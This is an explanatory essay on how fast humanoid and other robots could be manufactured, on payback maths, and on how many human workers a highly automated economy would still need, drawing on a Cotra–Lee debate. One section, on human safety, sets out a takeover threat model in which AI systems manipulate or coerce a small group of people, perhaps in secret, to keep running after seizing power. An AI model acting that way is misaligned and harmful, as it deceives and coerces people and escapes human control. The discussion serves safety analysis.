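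Robots have done much better at sorting packages. In May 2026, Figure set three of its newer robots to turn packages barcode-down on a conveyor belt. They processed 249,560 packages in 200 hours without a hardware failure, according to heise online's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. In a separate ten-hour contest, an intern beat a robot by 12,924 packages to 12,732, reports Spider's Web's *Robot za miliardy przegrał z praktykantem. To jest złoto* (2026). The intern averaged 2.79 seconds per package, including breaks, and the robot 2.83. So a humanoid body can already do at least one very simple task at nearly human speed. However, Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* reports that the robots left some barcodes facing the wrong way and knocked a package off the belt.

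Batteries have improved as well. In January 2026, Brooks complained that humanoids ran for minutes and could not recharge themselves. Money.bg's *Роботи вършат човешка работа над седмица без спиране* reports that by May, Figure's sorting robots worked for about four hours and then walked to a wireless charger unaided. But one robot worked at a time while the other two charged or waited, so each worked only about 67 of the 200 hours.

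Simpler machines can last much longer. A Sawyer, a one-armed robot without legs from Brooks's former company, had run for 35,236 hours, or about four years of continuous use, when a factory in Oregon shut it down in late 2025. Lee's worry about wear therefore applies mainly to machines that walk and have many small joints, and much factory work needs neither feature.

### How long a robot takes to repay its price

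Slow, unreliable robots can still be worth buying if they are cheap enough. Binder expects a humanoid made in the same quantities as cars to cost tens of thousands of dollars. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized one for about $13,500. The time a robot takes to repay its price is

*T* = *C*/(*w* × *s* × *u*)

where *C* is the price of the robot, *w* is the hourly cost of the worker it replaces, *s* is its speed relative to that worker, and *u* is the share of the time it is running. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot works at human speed around the clock and replaces labour that costs $30 an hour. It repays its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. In that time it does the work of about four full-time employees, because 168 hours a week is a little over four normal working weeks.

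If the robot works at half speed and runs half the time, it replaces $7.50 of labour per hour of elapsed time and needs 4,000 hours, or about 24 weeks, to pay for itself. The same is true of a robot that never stops but takes four times as long as a person, as the woman with numbed fingertips did. Most businesses would still welcome an investment that repaid itself in under six months. Where labour costs $5 an hour, though, the slow robot would take 2.7 years.

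Early failure is far more expensive. Suppose the robot breaks beyond repair after 30 days, or 720 hours. If it worked at full speed around the clock, it has replaced $21,600 of labour, and its owner has lost $8,400. If it worked at half speed for half the time, it has replaced only $5,400 of labour, and the loss is $24,600.

If a technician can repair the robot each month for $3,000, the fast one still earns back its price in about seven weeks. The slow one needs more than a year, even if repairs take no time. These calculations also leave out electricity, computing and the cost of fitting the robot into a production line. For today's industrial arms, that often costs several times as much as the arm itself. Binder expects AGI to remove most of the fitting cost because it could work out the process itself.

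Payback estimates for actual workplaces are longer than six weeks. According to Money.bg, a humanoid costing $50,000 to $80,000 pays for itself in 12 to 18 months in an American warehouse. The formula gives a similar result if the robot replaces one full-time worker at $30 an hour, rather than four. Centrum.cz reports that nobody has yet publicly shown that a humanoid repaid its cost in a car factory. *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (Robotics & Automation News, 2026) reports that the logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 humanoids over four years if trials succeed. GXO would pay for them as a service, which usually means the supplier bears the cost of breakdowns.

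AGI could make the robots faster and let them do more kinds of work, but it would not by itself make their batteries, motors and gears last longer. Each of Figure's sorting robots would have had to work about 15 times as long as it did in May to reach the 1,000 hours in Binder's example.

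## How fast robots could be manufactured

If engineers solved the problems of dexterity and wear, and a robot could do most manual jobs for less than a worker costs, employers would want millions of robots. Denain and Rivière estimate how quickly production could grow from that point. They assume that human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion, without planning by superintelligent AI. They also leave out robots that build robots, which they expect to matter only once many capable robots are in use. Their figures are therefore a rough estimate of what present industry could do if money and orders were almost unlimited.

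### Growth so far

From 2022 to 2025, annual production of humanoids doubled every 6 months. Quadrupeds doubled every 10 months, drones every 33, wheeled robots every 42, and robotic arms every 98 months (about eight years). If the humanoid trend continued to 2031, factories would make about 75 million humanoids that year, nearly as many as the cars they make each year now.

Denain and Rivière think the humanoid trend is probably an anomaly. It began with a few hundred robots a year, and growing from a few hundred to a few thousand is much easier than growing from 500,000 to a million. Present orders are also mostly for research and marketing, so they are a poor guide to what factories and warehouses would buy. The quadruped trend is more reliable because production is about five times larger and customers put the machines to practical use.

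Humanoid production has kept growing quickly since. Makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier (Counterpoint Research, 2026). They shipped another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to the same firm's data (IT之家, *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台*, 2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. That would be 3.4 times the 16,000 installed in 2025 (Counterpoint Research, *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*), which implies a doubling time of about seven months.

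But in the first half of 2026, more than 60 percent of humanoids still went into entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Manufacturing took 13 percent and warehousing 5 percent, or about 4,000 robots in total. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from places such as theme parks, shops and reception desks, while factories and warehouses were still running trials. TechNode (2026) reports a rival count of 19,100 humanoids for the first half, with more than 70 percent in industrial and commercial uses, though "commercial" could include entertainment in places such as shopping centres.

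A company's production total may include robots that are still in a warehouse or have already worn out. Unitree made more than 6,500 humanoids in 2025 but shipped a little over 5,500, according to Gasgoo's *Annual Champion Changes Hands?*. Its rival AgiBot had made 20,000 by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), but that total covers the company's whole history.

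### What happened in wartime

A robot that could replace most manual workers would cause a demand shock, a sudden jump in orders far beyond what existing plants can fill. Denain and Rivière looked for past demand shocks and compared the factor by which production grew each year before and after them. The last column here shows the later factor divided by the earlier one.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
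|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0-fold | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| Small attack drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

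Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock speeds up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2, and that industry can sustain the faster rate for years if the demand lasts. That range fits the planes, tanks and shells. Synthetic rubber far exceeded it, but production started from almost nothing, and the industry took four years to build even with massive government funding. The drones fall below the range, although Denain and Rivière mention them among their main examples.

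For quadrupeds, a 10-month doubling time equals 2.3-fold growth a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.2-fold to 5.1-fold growth a year, or a doubling time of roughly five to seven months. The same method gives doubling times of 10 to 16 months for drones, arms and wheeled robots.

Denain and Rivière imagine a shock at the end of 2027, when they assume factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year and the doubling time for production has slowed to nine months. This still looks realistic. Shipments in the third quarter of 2026 were equivalent to 64,000 a year, and doubling every nine months would bring them to about 230,000 a year by the end of 2027. Three years of wartime acceleration after the shock would bring production to between 10 and 30 million a year.

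The upper figure is hard to believe because it requires humanoid production to grow about 5.5-fold a year for three years, faster than anything in the table. Denain and Rivière are unsure whether the wartime cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic. They could be too pessimistic because the market for a general-purpose worker would be far larger than the market for tanks, so companies could raise more money and would have stronger reasons to remove obstacles. But a wartime government can order a carmaker to stop making cars, which could make the wartime cases too optimistic.

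### Building the factories

Most robots have to be built in factories, and a factory's production line usually takes longer to finish than the building, because workers have to install precision equipment, test it and learn to run it. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. Denain and Rivière put the fastest realistic time in China at six to nine months, where ten to twelve is more common. In most Western countries, a new plant takes at least two years, but converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months. Ford switched a large plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

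Ten million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet of factory, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that about 40,000 people could build the plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The second estimate looks low, because at the 12 robots per employee that they assume for Agility's RoboFab, ten million humanoids would take more than 800,000 workers. They acknowledge that RoboFab's staffing implies a number above their range, but expect larger plants to need fewer people per robot. Even 800,000 is a tiny share of the world's 3.6 billion workers, so a labour shortage would probably not stop the expansion.

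Tesla's ongoing conversion of a car plant to make its Optimus humanoid suggests that reaching the intended production rate can take longer than converting the plant. Tesla stopped making two car models at its plant in Fremont, California, in spring 2026 and cleared the old line in 46 days, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. By October it had begun early production, which fits the estimate of six to ten months. But Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that the line will take at least another year to reach its intended rate of 20,000 robots a week. Most of the equipment is in place, but parts of the design are still changing. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) says Tesla still has to debug about 10,000 parts and production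 details, and that Chinese limits on exports of rare-earth magnets are holding it back.

Tesla is also building a second robot factory in Texas. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the site was bare ground in late March 2026 and had most of its steel frame by September. The factory's long-term target is 10 million robots a year. *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana* (iProfesional, 2026) points out that this target and the one million a year for Fremont are planned capacities, and that Tesla has not disclosed how many robots it makes now.

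Toyota estimates that it could need about 400,000 robots from 2028, but La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026) reports that most would be conventional industrial machines, some of them replacing old equipment, and that Toyota has not approved a budget.

A Western factory may also depend on foreign parts. No one in the United States makes the actuators that move a humanoid, according to *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* (2026). The paper compares this with the American effort to make drones domestically, which began in 2020 and is still incomplete.

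### Why gearboxes are the limit

For each robot part, Denain and Rivière divided the world's annual output by the number that one robot needs. The part with the lowest result limits how many robots can be built each year.

Most parts are plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras and tens of billions of bearings a year, so a million humanoids would hardly affect those markets. The current supply of servo motors would be enough for about 4.5 million humanoids a year, planetary roller screws for 1.5 million, and torque sensors or high-resolution encoders for 1.25 million. Reducers would limit production the most. These are the precision gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint, and a humanoid contains 20 to 40 of them.

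| Type of reducer | Typical place | World output per year | Number per humanoid | Humanoids possible per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary | thighs | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | wrists and fingers | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

Present industry could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the output of 2025, if humanoid makers got every reducer in the world. To do that, they would have to outbid the makers of industrial arms, who need the same parts.

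The ceiling also assumes a fairly simple robot. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators per hand, and if most makers copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. If all the extra reducers were strain wave gears, today's supply would be enough for only about 210,000 humanoids a year. Existing suppliers also mostly make gears much larger than those used in fingers. But a robot that moves boxes doesn't need such hands, and simple grippers can already do some precise work.

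Reducers are hard to make, but much easier than chips. Their tolerances are measured in micrometres instead of nanometres, and the factories need no clean rooms. Chinese suppliers are investing heavily and accept lower profits than the established Japanese firms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without a shock, in line with the industry's expansion plans. With a shock, they think it could grow 10-fold to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. This higher estimate is a judgement, and none of their wartime cases involved precision gears.

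### Production by the end of 2030

If the shock comes at the end of 2027, companies would spend much of 2028 building plants, leaving about two years of full-speed production before the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière think a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by then. They call 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on time. More than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands.

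Other types of robots could be made in larger numbers. Quadrupeds need fewer small reducers, and the central estimate for them is 8 to 15 million a year. Drone makers can start before anyone has built a large factory, so 100 to 200 million drones a year seems achievable. A billion a year would require far more propellers than the world can now make.

These scenarios assume a sudden jump in demand for robots, and ordinary market forecasts are lower. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts shipments of just over 510,000 humanoids in 2030. Bank of America expects 1.2 million, according to Fortune (2026). Such forecasts can prove wrong within months. Bank of America also predicted 90,000 for 2026, which now looks much too high. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Morgan Stanley expected about 28,000 sales in China that year. Chinese makers have almost certainly passed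 that number already.

### Converting the car industry

*How quickly could robots scale up?* by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a far higher estimate. Todd calculates that a $10,000 robot working around the clock for three years would cost about 40 cents an hour in hardware, and concludes that demand could quickly reach a billion robots a year. He then compares the weight of robots with the weight of cars to see whether industry could supply that many.

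The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kilograms each weigh 135 billion kilograms. A humanoid robot weighs about 80 kilograms, so the same weight would make 1.7 billion robots. Todd assumes that half of the capacity would carry over and rounds the result to a billion robots a year, a rate perhaps reached in less than five years. He calls this an order-of-magnitude estimate, asks readers who know manufacturing to check it, and warns that the supply of some input, such as a sensor, could be the real limit. He thinks the expansion would take much longer if nobody could convert the car plants. If output doubled every year, it would take 17 years to go from 10,000 robots a year to a billion.

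Weight is a good guide to how much steel and aluminium the robots would need, but not to the difficulty of making light parts that take a lot of precise machining. Making a billion of Denain and Rivière's humanoids a year would require 6 billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times what the world makes now, and 800 times the present output of torque sensors. Batteries would be far less of a problem, since a billion robots at about 2 kilowatt-hours each would use as much battery capacity as the world currently makes in a year.

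Binder argues that humanoids use much the same parts as cars, such as motors, batteries, electronics and sensors. The general categories are the same, but a car factory can't simply order the robot versions from its existing suppliers. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said on a call with investors in 2026 that for Optimus "there is no supply chain", according to AllMind's transcript. Tesla has had to build one or make the parts itself. In October, its engineers still had doubts about the reliability of the robot's custom gears.

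Estimates of robot output based on factory space vary widely. Car plants make about 0.1 vehicles per square foot each year, and Denain and Rivière expect robot plants to make about 0.09 humanoids. At that density, all the world's car plants together would make about 80 million humanoids a year, a twelfth of Todd's figure of a billion. Tesla's plan for Fremont is closer to Todd's figure, which works out to eleven robots for each car. Tesla wants to make a million robots a year in the space where the old line could make roughly 100,000 cars, or ten robots for each car. If Tesla reaches its target, assembly space will look like a much smaller obstacle than parts.

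Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave faster guesses in a reply to Todd. He thought that if people expanded production with the urgency of the Second World War, it could grow tenfold a year and reach a billion robots within five years. If superintelligent AI directed all the work and governments waived the usual rules, he guessed it would take about a year.

His own reading of the war supports a slower pace. He recalled that combat aircraft production grew tenfold in the first year or two and then roughly doubled each year. At those rates, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take about 15 years. Todd also replied that wartime industry had never kept up tenfold growth for five years.

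No historical case supports the one-year guess. New plants take six to nine months to build even in China, so superintelligent planners would have little time to spare in multiplying the supply of reducers, the precision gearboxes in robot joints, 2,000-fold, unless they designed robots that don't need them. Redesign is more promising, because direct-drive motors, cables and hydraulics can all move a joint without a reducer, but nobody has settled whether any of these would be cheap and durable enough. Todd's own guess is that superintelligence could make the expansion two to ten times faster than in past industries.

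### How long a billion robots would take

Replacing workers depends on the stock of working robots. Suppose factories make 7.5 million humanoids in 2030, the middle of Denain and Rivière's plausible range, and production doubles every year afterwards. The total made by the end of year *n* after 2030 is

7.5 million × (2^(*n*+1) − 1)

The last column of this table assumes that each robot works for five years and then goes to scrap. All figures are in millions.

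| Year | Made that year | Made in total | Still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 2032 | 30 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| 2034 | 120 | 232.5 | 232.5 |
| 2035 | 240 | 472.5 | 465 |
| 2036 | 480 | 952.5 | 930 |
| 2037 | 960 | 1,912.5 | 1,860 |

The total passes a billion early in 2037, a little over nine years after the shock. The working fleet reaches a billion only a couple of weeks later, despite wear, because most of the robots are new when production doubles every year. Even if each robot lasted just one year, the fleet would reach a billion in 2038.

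The starting point matters less than the growth rate. If production doubled every year, starting with only 2 million robots in 2030 would delay the total from passing a billion until late 2038. Growth of 30 percent a year, which Todd says many large companies have sustained, would delay it until 2044. Annual doubling is a strong assumption at this scale, since in 2037 factories would make more than ten humanoids for every car they make today. In the baseline model of *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026), growth slows and humanoids still do not outnumber people in 2100. They overtake people only if robots add substantially to production.

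In his debate with Cotra, Lee estimated that getting from a working prototype with human abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots would take 10 to 20 years (Cotra and Lee). The table reaches 100 million in 2033, six years after the shock, which is clearly faster than Lee expects. It is also slightly faster than he expects for a billion. The two estimates may also start at different points, because a prototype can have every human ability and still be too expensive or fragile to cause a rush of orders.

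Wear matters much more once the fleet stops growing. Maintaining a fleet of a billion robots would take 200 million new ones a year if each lasted five years, and 333 million if each lasted three, as Todd assumes. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) calls durability the first bottleneck to using robot hands, and notes that the forearm was the most common point of failure in Figure's trial at BMW. Musk said in October that Tesla still had to make sure Optimus would not wear out after a month of use. If robots lasted only a month, a fleet of a billion would need 12 billion replacements a year.

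## The work that would still need people, and how many

Residual human work means the production tasks that people must do because machines still cannot. For example, a person will have to mend a robot's broken elbow until other robots can do it reliably. Repairing a chip-making machine that has failed in an unfamiliar way would probably count for a long time. Work that people merely prefer to get from other people does not count, because industry could keep running without it. Binder gives singing and babysitting as examples.

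The share of work left to people determines whether a robot-run economy would need hundreds of millions of them or a few thousand, even though that share can look trivial as a percentage.

### One task in twenty

Binder argues that a few tasks machines can't do would do little to slow an expansion, because workers whose other tasks are automated can take over the ones that remain. If people must still do one task in 20, output can grow 20-fold before the economy needs more workers. Binder expects that engineers will probably have worked out how to automate the rest by then.

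The same fraction looks much less favourable to someone who wants an economy with few people. If output stays at today's level, a twentieth of the work still occupies a twentieth of the workforce, or 180 million people. The general rule is

*N* = 3.6 billion × *h* × *Y*

where *N* is the number of workers needed, *h* is the share of today's working hours per unit of output that machines cannot take over, and *Y* is output as a multiple of today's. The third column of this table assumes that 45 percent of people work, roughly as they do now.

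| Share of work left to people | Workers needed for today's output | Population they would come from | Growth possible with today's workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 180 million | 400 million | 20-fold |
| 1% | 36 million | 80 million | 100-fold |
| 0.1% | 3.6 million | 8 million | 1,000-fold |
| 0.01% | 360,000 | 800,000 | 10,000-fold |

Raising automation from 95 to 99 percent cuts the necessary population by four-fifths, because the share of work left to people falls from 5 percent to 1 percent. A population of 100 million, with 45 million workers, could maintain the world's present output only if machines did almost 99 percent of the work.

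But such a population, living as Americans do, would need only about 4 percent of the world's output, and doing a twentieth of the work behind that output would take about 7 million people. There is a minimum population only because some work doesn't shrink as output falls. A power grid, for example, needs somebody who understands it whether it serves a hundred million people or one million. If all the remaining work shrank in proportion to output, there would be no minimum, because fewer people would want fewer goods and so need fewer repairers.

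### Whether the freed workers could do what is left

Binder counts tasks, but the economy would run short of hours of human work. Machines often take over quick, repetitive tasks first, so the remaining ones may be slow. If the 5% of tasks that still need people take up a fifth of today's working time, output can grow only fivefold before labour runs short, and producing today's output would still take 720 million people.

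If people did only the 6 percent of American industrial labour that Binder classes as maintenance and repair, output could grow up to about 17-fold. But an economy with robots in every workplace would have far more machinery to repair. If each unit of output required twice as much repair work, output could grow only about eightfold.

The argument also assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining jobs. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) argues that automating the inexpert parts of an occupation raises the skill it demands, so fewer people can enter it, while automating the expert parts opens it to more people. Both would probably happen. Almost anyone could learn to carry a box of parts to a robot, but a laid-off truck driver could not soon repair a high-voltage transformer.

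An electrician's apprenticeship in the United States usually takes four or five years. If automated output doubled every year, it would grow 20-fold in 4.3 years, so the economy would use up its spare labour at about the time the first new electricians qualified. Training someone to do a single type of repair would be much quicker, especially with an AGI giving instructions through an earpiece. The instructions would help more when the worker lacks knowledge than when the job requires manual skill that comes with practice.

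### Weak links

Economists have a formal way to describe tasks that cannot replace one another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat them as weak links, meaning that every task is essential and plenty of one cannot make up for too little of another. A carmaker with unlimited paint and no brakes has nothing to sell. In the simplest version of their formula, output is

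*Y* = (*Y*₁^((σ−1)/σ) + *Y*₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Here *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on are the amounts of each task, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can replace another. Tasks are weak links when σ is below 1. If σ is 0.5, the formula reduces to

1/*Y* = 1/*Y*₁ + 1/*Y*₂ + …

Suppose production consists of 20 tasks and the economy does 20 units of each. Output is then 1. Machines now multiply the work done on 19 of the tasks, while the same people keep doing the twentieth at the old rate.

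| Machines multiply the 19 tasks by | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 16.8 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 |
| infinity | 20 |

The first tenfold increase in machine work multiplies output almost sevenfold. Increasing machine work from 100 to 1,000 times its starting level adds only 17 percent to output, and no number of machines can raise output above 20 times its starting level.

That ceiling matches Binder's figure partly by coincidence, because in this example nobody has changed jobs. If the workers from the other 19 tasks moved to the last one and did it equally well, the ceiling would rise from 20 to 400. Binder's figure corresponds to a stricter case, in which tasks must come in fixed proportions (σ close to zero). Output then cannot rise until the workers move, and afterwards it can rise 20-fold. Moving the workers therefore raises the limit 20-fold in both cases.

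Workers can move between tasks in Jones and Tonetti's full model too, and growth still picks up very slowly. When they fit the model to the history of American business, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If they instead assume the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but only after machines take over the last weak links. Incomes then become infinite around 2060, which in practice means the model stops being useful.

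These results do not refute Binder, because machines in the model take over tasks gradually, whereas Binder starts from an AGI that can already do nearly all of them. The numbers are also tentative. Jones and Tonetti estimated the past pace of automation by querying ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic", and warn that their figures may change. In the January 2026 version of the paper, growth eventually rose to at least 5 percent a year in every scenario.

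That January version by Jones and Tonetti includes a case in which a small set of tasks stays with people for good. In the long run, growth falls back to the slow rate at which people get better at their work, and workers receive all of the economy's income. That is the opposite of the outcome in Restrepo's model, where the tasks left to people are inessential. The two models need not conflict, because they make different assumptions about whether the leftover tasks are essential, like chip repair, or inessential, like singing.

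Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of necessary tasks. It expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the fastest of Jones's scenarios. Jones and Tonetti allow new ways of doing an old task, but they don't allow a task to disappear. Their example is tilling soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Some of the work left for people would disappear, however. For example, nobody has to crawl under a floor to connect a cable if the architect puts the cable where a robot can reach it.

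Growth can also stay very fast for a long time without full automation. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* modified Tom Davidson's model of AI-driven growth so that automation stopped permanently at a chosen ceiling.

| Most tasks AI can ever automate | Fastest yearly growth of world output | Years of growth above 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 81% | 2037–2100 |
| 95% | 71% | 2037–2084 |
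| 80% | 44% | 2038–2052 |
| 40% | 12% | 2044–2049 |

The dates depend entirely on Davidson's assumptions about AI, but the pattern supports Binder's claim that a missing twentieth need not stop an expansion for decades. It doesn't support the idea that the economy would need few people, because if labour were the only scarce input, employers would want every worker they could get for the remaining tasks.

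Much depends on σ, which nobody has measured for an economy that hardly uses labour. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of about 0.4 to 0.5 for replacing workers with capital today. Others have argued that remote work replaces on-site work so easily that expanding it greatly would raise output enormously, which requires a σ well above 1. *Comment on Barnett 2025* replies that a single figure for the whole economy can't rule out a bottleneck. An insurer may easily replace a visit with a video call while a mine cannot replace a visit from its mechanic, and an average of the two would not show the mine's bottleneck.

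### Somebody has to be at the mine

Lee's objection about the Chilean mine is about work that does not shrink with output. Even if machines do 99 percent of the work there, the mine still needs at least one mechanic in Chile. Lee's other examples are logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables, and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. These jobs are so scattered that the people who do them could not all live in one region.

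A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four people working 40 hours each. Suppose, for illustration, that industry depended on 100,000 mines, plants, ports and substations. If each needed one person on duty, the total would be over 400,000 workers. If each needed ten on duty at once, because no one person knows every machine, it would be over 4 million.

Travelling crews would reduce the number of people needed wherever a site can wait for repairs. Many wind farms already work this way, because one idle turbine costs little. A mine with a large stockpile could wait several days for a mechanic, but a power grid or a chip plant could not. Spare machines also let a site wait, so an economy could to some extent build extra capacity instead of keeping people nearby.

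Lee thought that a society run by AI, with people following its instructions, would need tens of millions of people. Later he was less sure, saying it could need millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. His first figure is roughly the number of people the world economy would need if machines did 99 percent of its work, the level of automation he expects companies to aim for.

Cotra suggested a far smaller number, asking Lee to imagine an AI population that depends on only a thousand unskilled people who follow its directions. She then clarified that she meant millions of robots, with perhaps thousands of people doing odd jobs. Lee rejected the number but agreed that people directed by AI could run a society a decade or more before robots could do everything. He hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

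His best argument was that an economy that needed only a thousand people for physical work would be very close to needing none, because an AI could replace them with humanoid robots. Even if the robots broke down every week, the AI could keep repairing or replacing them.

Lee's estimate covers modern civilisation with all its products, whereas Cotra's covers only the AI systems and whatever keeps them running. If her guess of tens of millions of people today means 30 million, machines would have to take over 99 percent of their work to cut the number to 300,000, and 99.99 percent to cut it to 3,000.

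A workforce of thousands would also have to cover many trades. US statistics divide the economy into 402 industries. If AI production needed just 100 of them, 4,000 people would mean 40 per industry, with fewer than ten on duty worldwide at any moment. That could work if AI supplied all the expertise and robots did nearly everything else, but it looks implausible for an economy where people still do most difficult repairs. However, neither Cotra nor Lee had data to support their numbers.

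### Why the number matters for human safety

Cotra wants to track this number because she studies whether AI systems could take over the world. She writes in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems that killed everyone before they could sustain themselves would also destroy themselves. An AI that wants to survive therefore has a reason to keep at least some people alive for as long as it needs them.

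Dependence on human workers gives much weaker protection against losing control. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and stay in power while people still did essential physical work for them. They might manipulate or coerce people into building what they needed, perhaps in secret. In the debate with Lee, she said it really matters whether they would need a million people, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. If they needed only thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. Recruiting ten million workers on several continents unnoticed would be far harder, and many of them could refuse.

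Binder makes a related argument about governments. States have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has helped keep rulers accountable. Rulers who live off oil revenue can already ignore their people, and full automation could put every government in that position. This danger could arrive long before AI is self-sufficient, because a government that needed 5 percent of its citizens to keep industry running might feel little pressure to please the other 95 percent.

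Needing only a few specialists would also make an economy fragile. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its risks forward, because damage to one link can do great harm. Someone could use a powerful AI to hack the financial system long before AI could run an economy.

### If the chip industry's staff vanished

A headcount treats workers as interchangeable, so it misses tacit knowledge, the things some of them know that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that every employee of the semiconductor industry disappears, while the machines, the textbooks and the rest of humanity remain. He thinks it could quite possibly take decades to get the chip plants running again. Thousands of people in Taiwan each look after something very specific and know, for instance, that one particular machine needs certain settings to prevent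 a certain problem.

Cotra replied that by the time AI could run a chip plant, companies would already have trained it on this knowledge, because automating the Taiwanese specialist's job would be profitable. She also said that AI might learn well enough to rediscover the knowledge. It would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee questioned whether the profits would be so large. A chip plant would save the salaries of a few thousand workers, but he doubted that it would run much faster without them. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more plants. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, and she doesn't expect TSMC to expand fast enough. If a shortage of experts limits new plants, an AI with their knowledge would be worth far more than their salaries. Lee accepted that more plants would be profitable. He suspected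 that the main obstacle to building them in America might be the difficulty of moving tacit knowledge from Taiwan.

That makes Cotra's first reply fairly convincing for chip plants. It is weaker for their suppliers, as Collier hinted when she said there may be less incentive to train AI on the many components further up the chain. A twelve-person firm that makes a special valve may go unnoticed until its valves stop arriving. The reply also depends on AI learning from the experts while they are still working.

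The speed of physical experiments limits the other route. A wafer typically spends two to three months in an advanced chip plant, so an AI that had to learn from ten complete production runs in sequence would need about two years, however fast it could think. It could shorten this by running many variations at once and testing single steps separately, but it would also have to relearn how to make the chemicals and spare parts. Lee's estimate of decades and Cotra's more hopeful view are both guesses, because no industry has ever lost its entire staff at once.

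If Cotra is right, AI would reduce the number of irreplaceable people well before robots took over their work. A plant that now needs one of the five people who understand a machine could instead employ anyone who can use a wrench and follow instructions.

### A factory that makes all its own parts

Engineers who design factories for space have thought about this problem for much longer, because sending people to make repairs there is difficult. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a lunar factory that could copy itself, designed in a 1980 summer study for NASA. A 100-ton "seed" factory would land on the Moon, dig up soil, extract useful elements, make parts from them and build more of the factory.

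The central difficulty, which the team called "closure", is whether a factory can make all of its own parts. To do so, it must obtain and shape all its materials, generate enough energy, and control every process without outside direction. It must also make enough of each part, quickly enough.

Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had concluded that particular production systems could reach 90 to 96 percent closure. Earth would supply the remaining 4 to 10 percent, which the engineers called "vitamin parts". These were light but hard-to-make items such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

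The team calculated how much more effort the last few percent would take. For each chemical element, the soil that the factory must process to make one kilogram of product is

*R* = *O* / (*E* × *I*)

where *O* is the element's share of the product, *I* is its share of the soil, and *E* is the fraction that the factory manages to extract. By the team's figures, lunar soil is 13.2 percent iron but has only 14.4 parts per million of copper, and the factory would extract 93 percent of each. If iron made up half the factory's weight, each kilogram of factory would need about 4 kilograms of soil to supply it. If copper made up just one percent, it would need nearly 750 kilograms.

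A design that used only 18 chemical elements needed 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory to reach full closure, while one that used the same 84 elements as American industry would have needed 2,984 kilograms. Both passed 90 percent closure at 14 kilograms or less. The team concluded that it might be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95 percent and import the rest.

These ratios don't carry over to Earth, which has rich copper ores and an industry that already exploits them. They also measure closure by weight, which hides most of the difficulty. A microchip weighs almost nothing, but making it takes some of the most complicated machinery in the world. A factory that makes 96 percent of its own weight could still lack most of the skills it needs.

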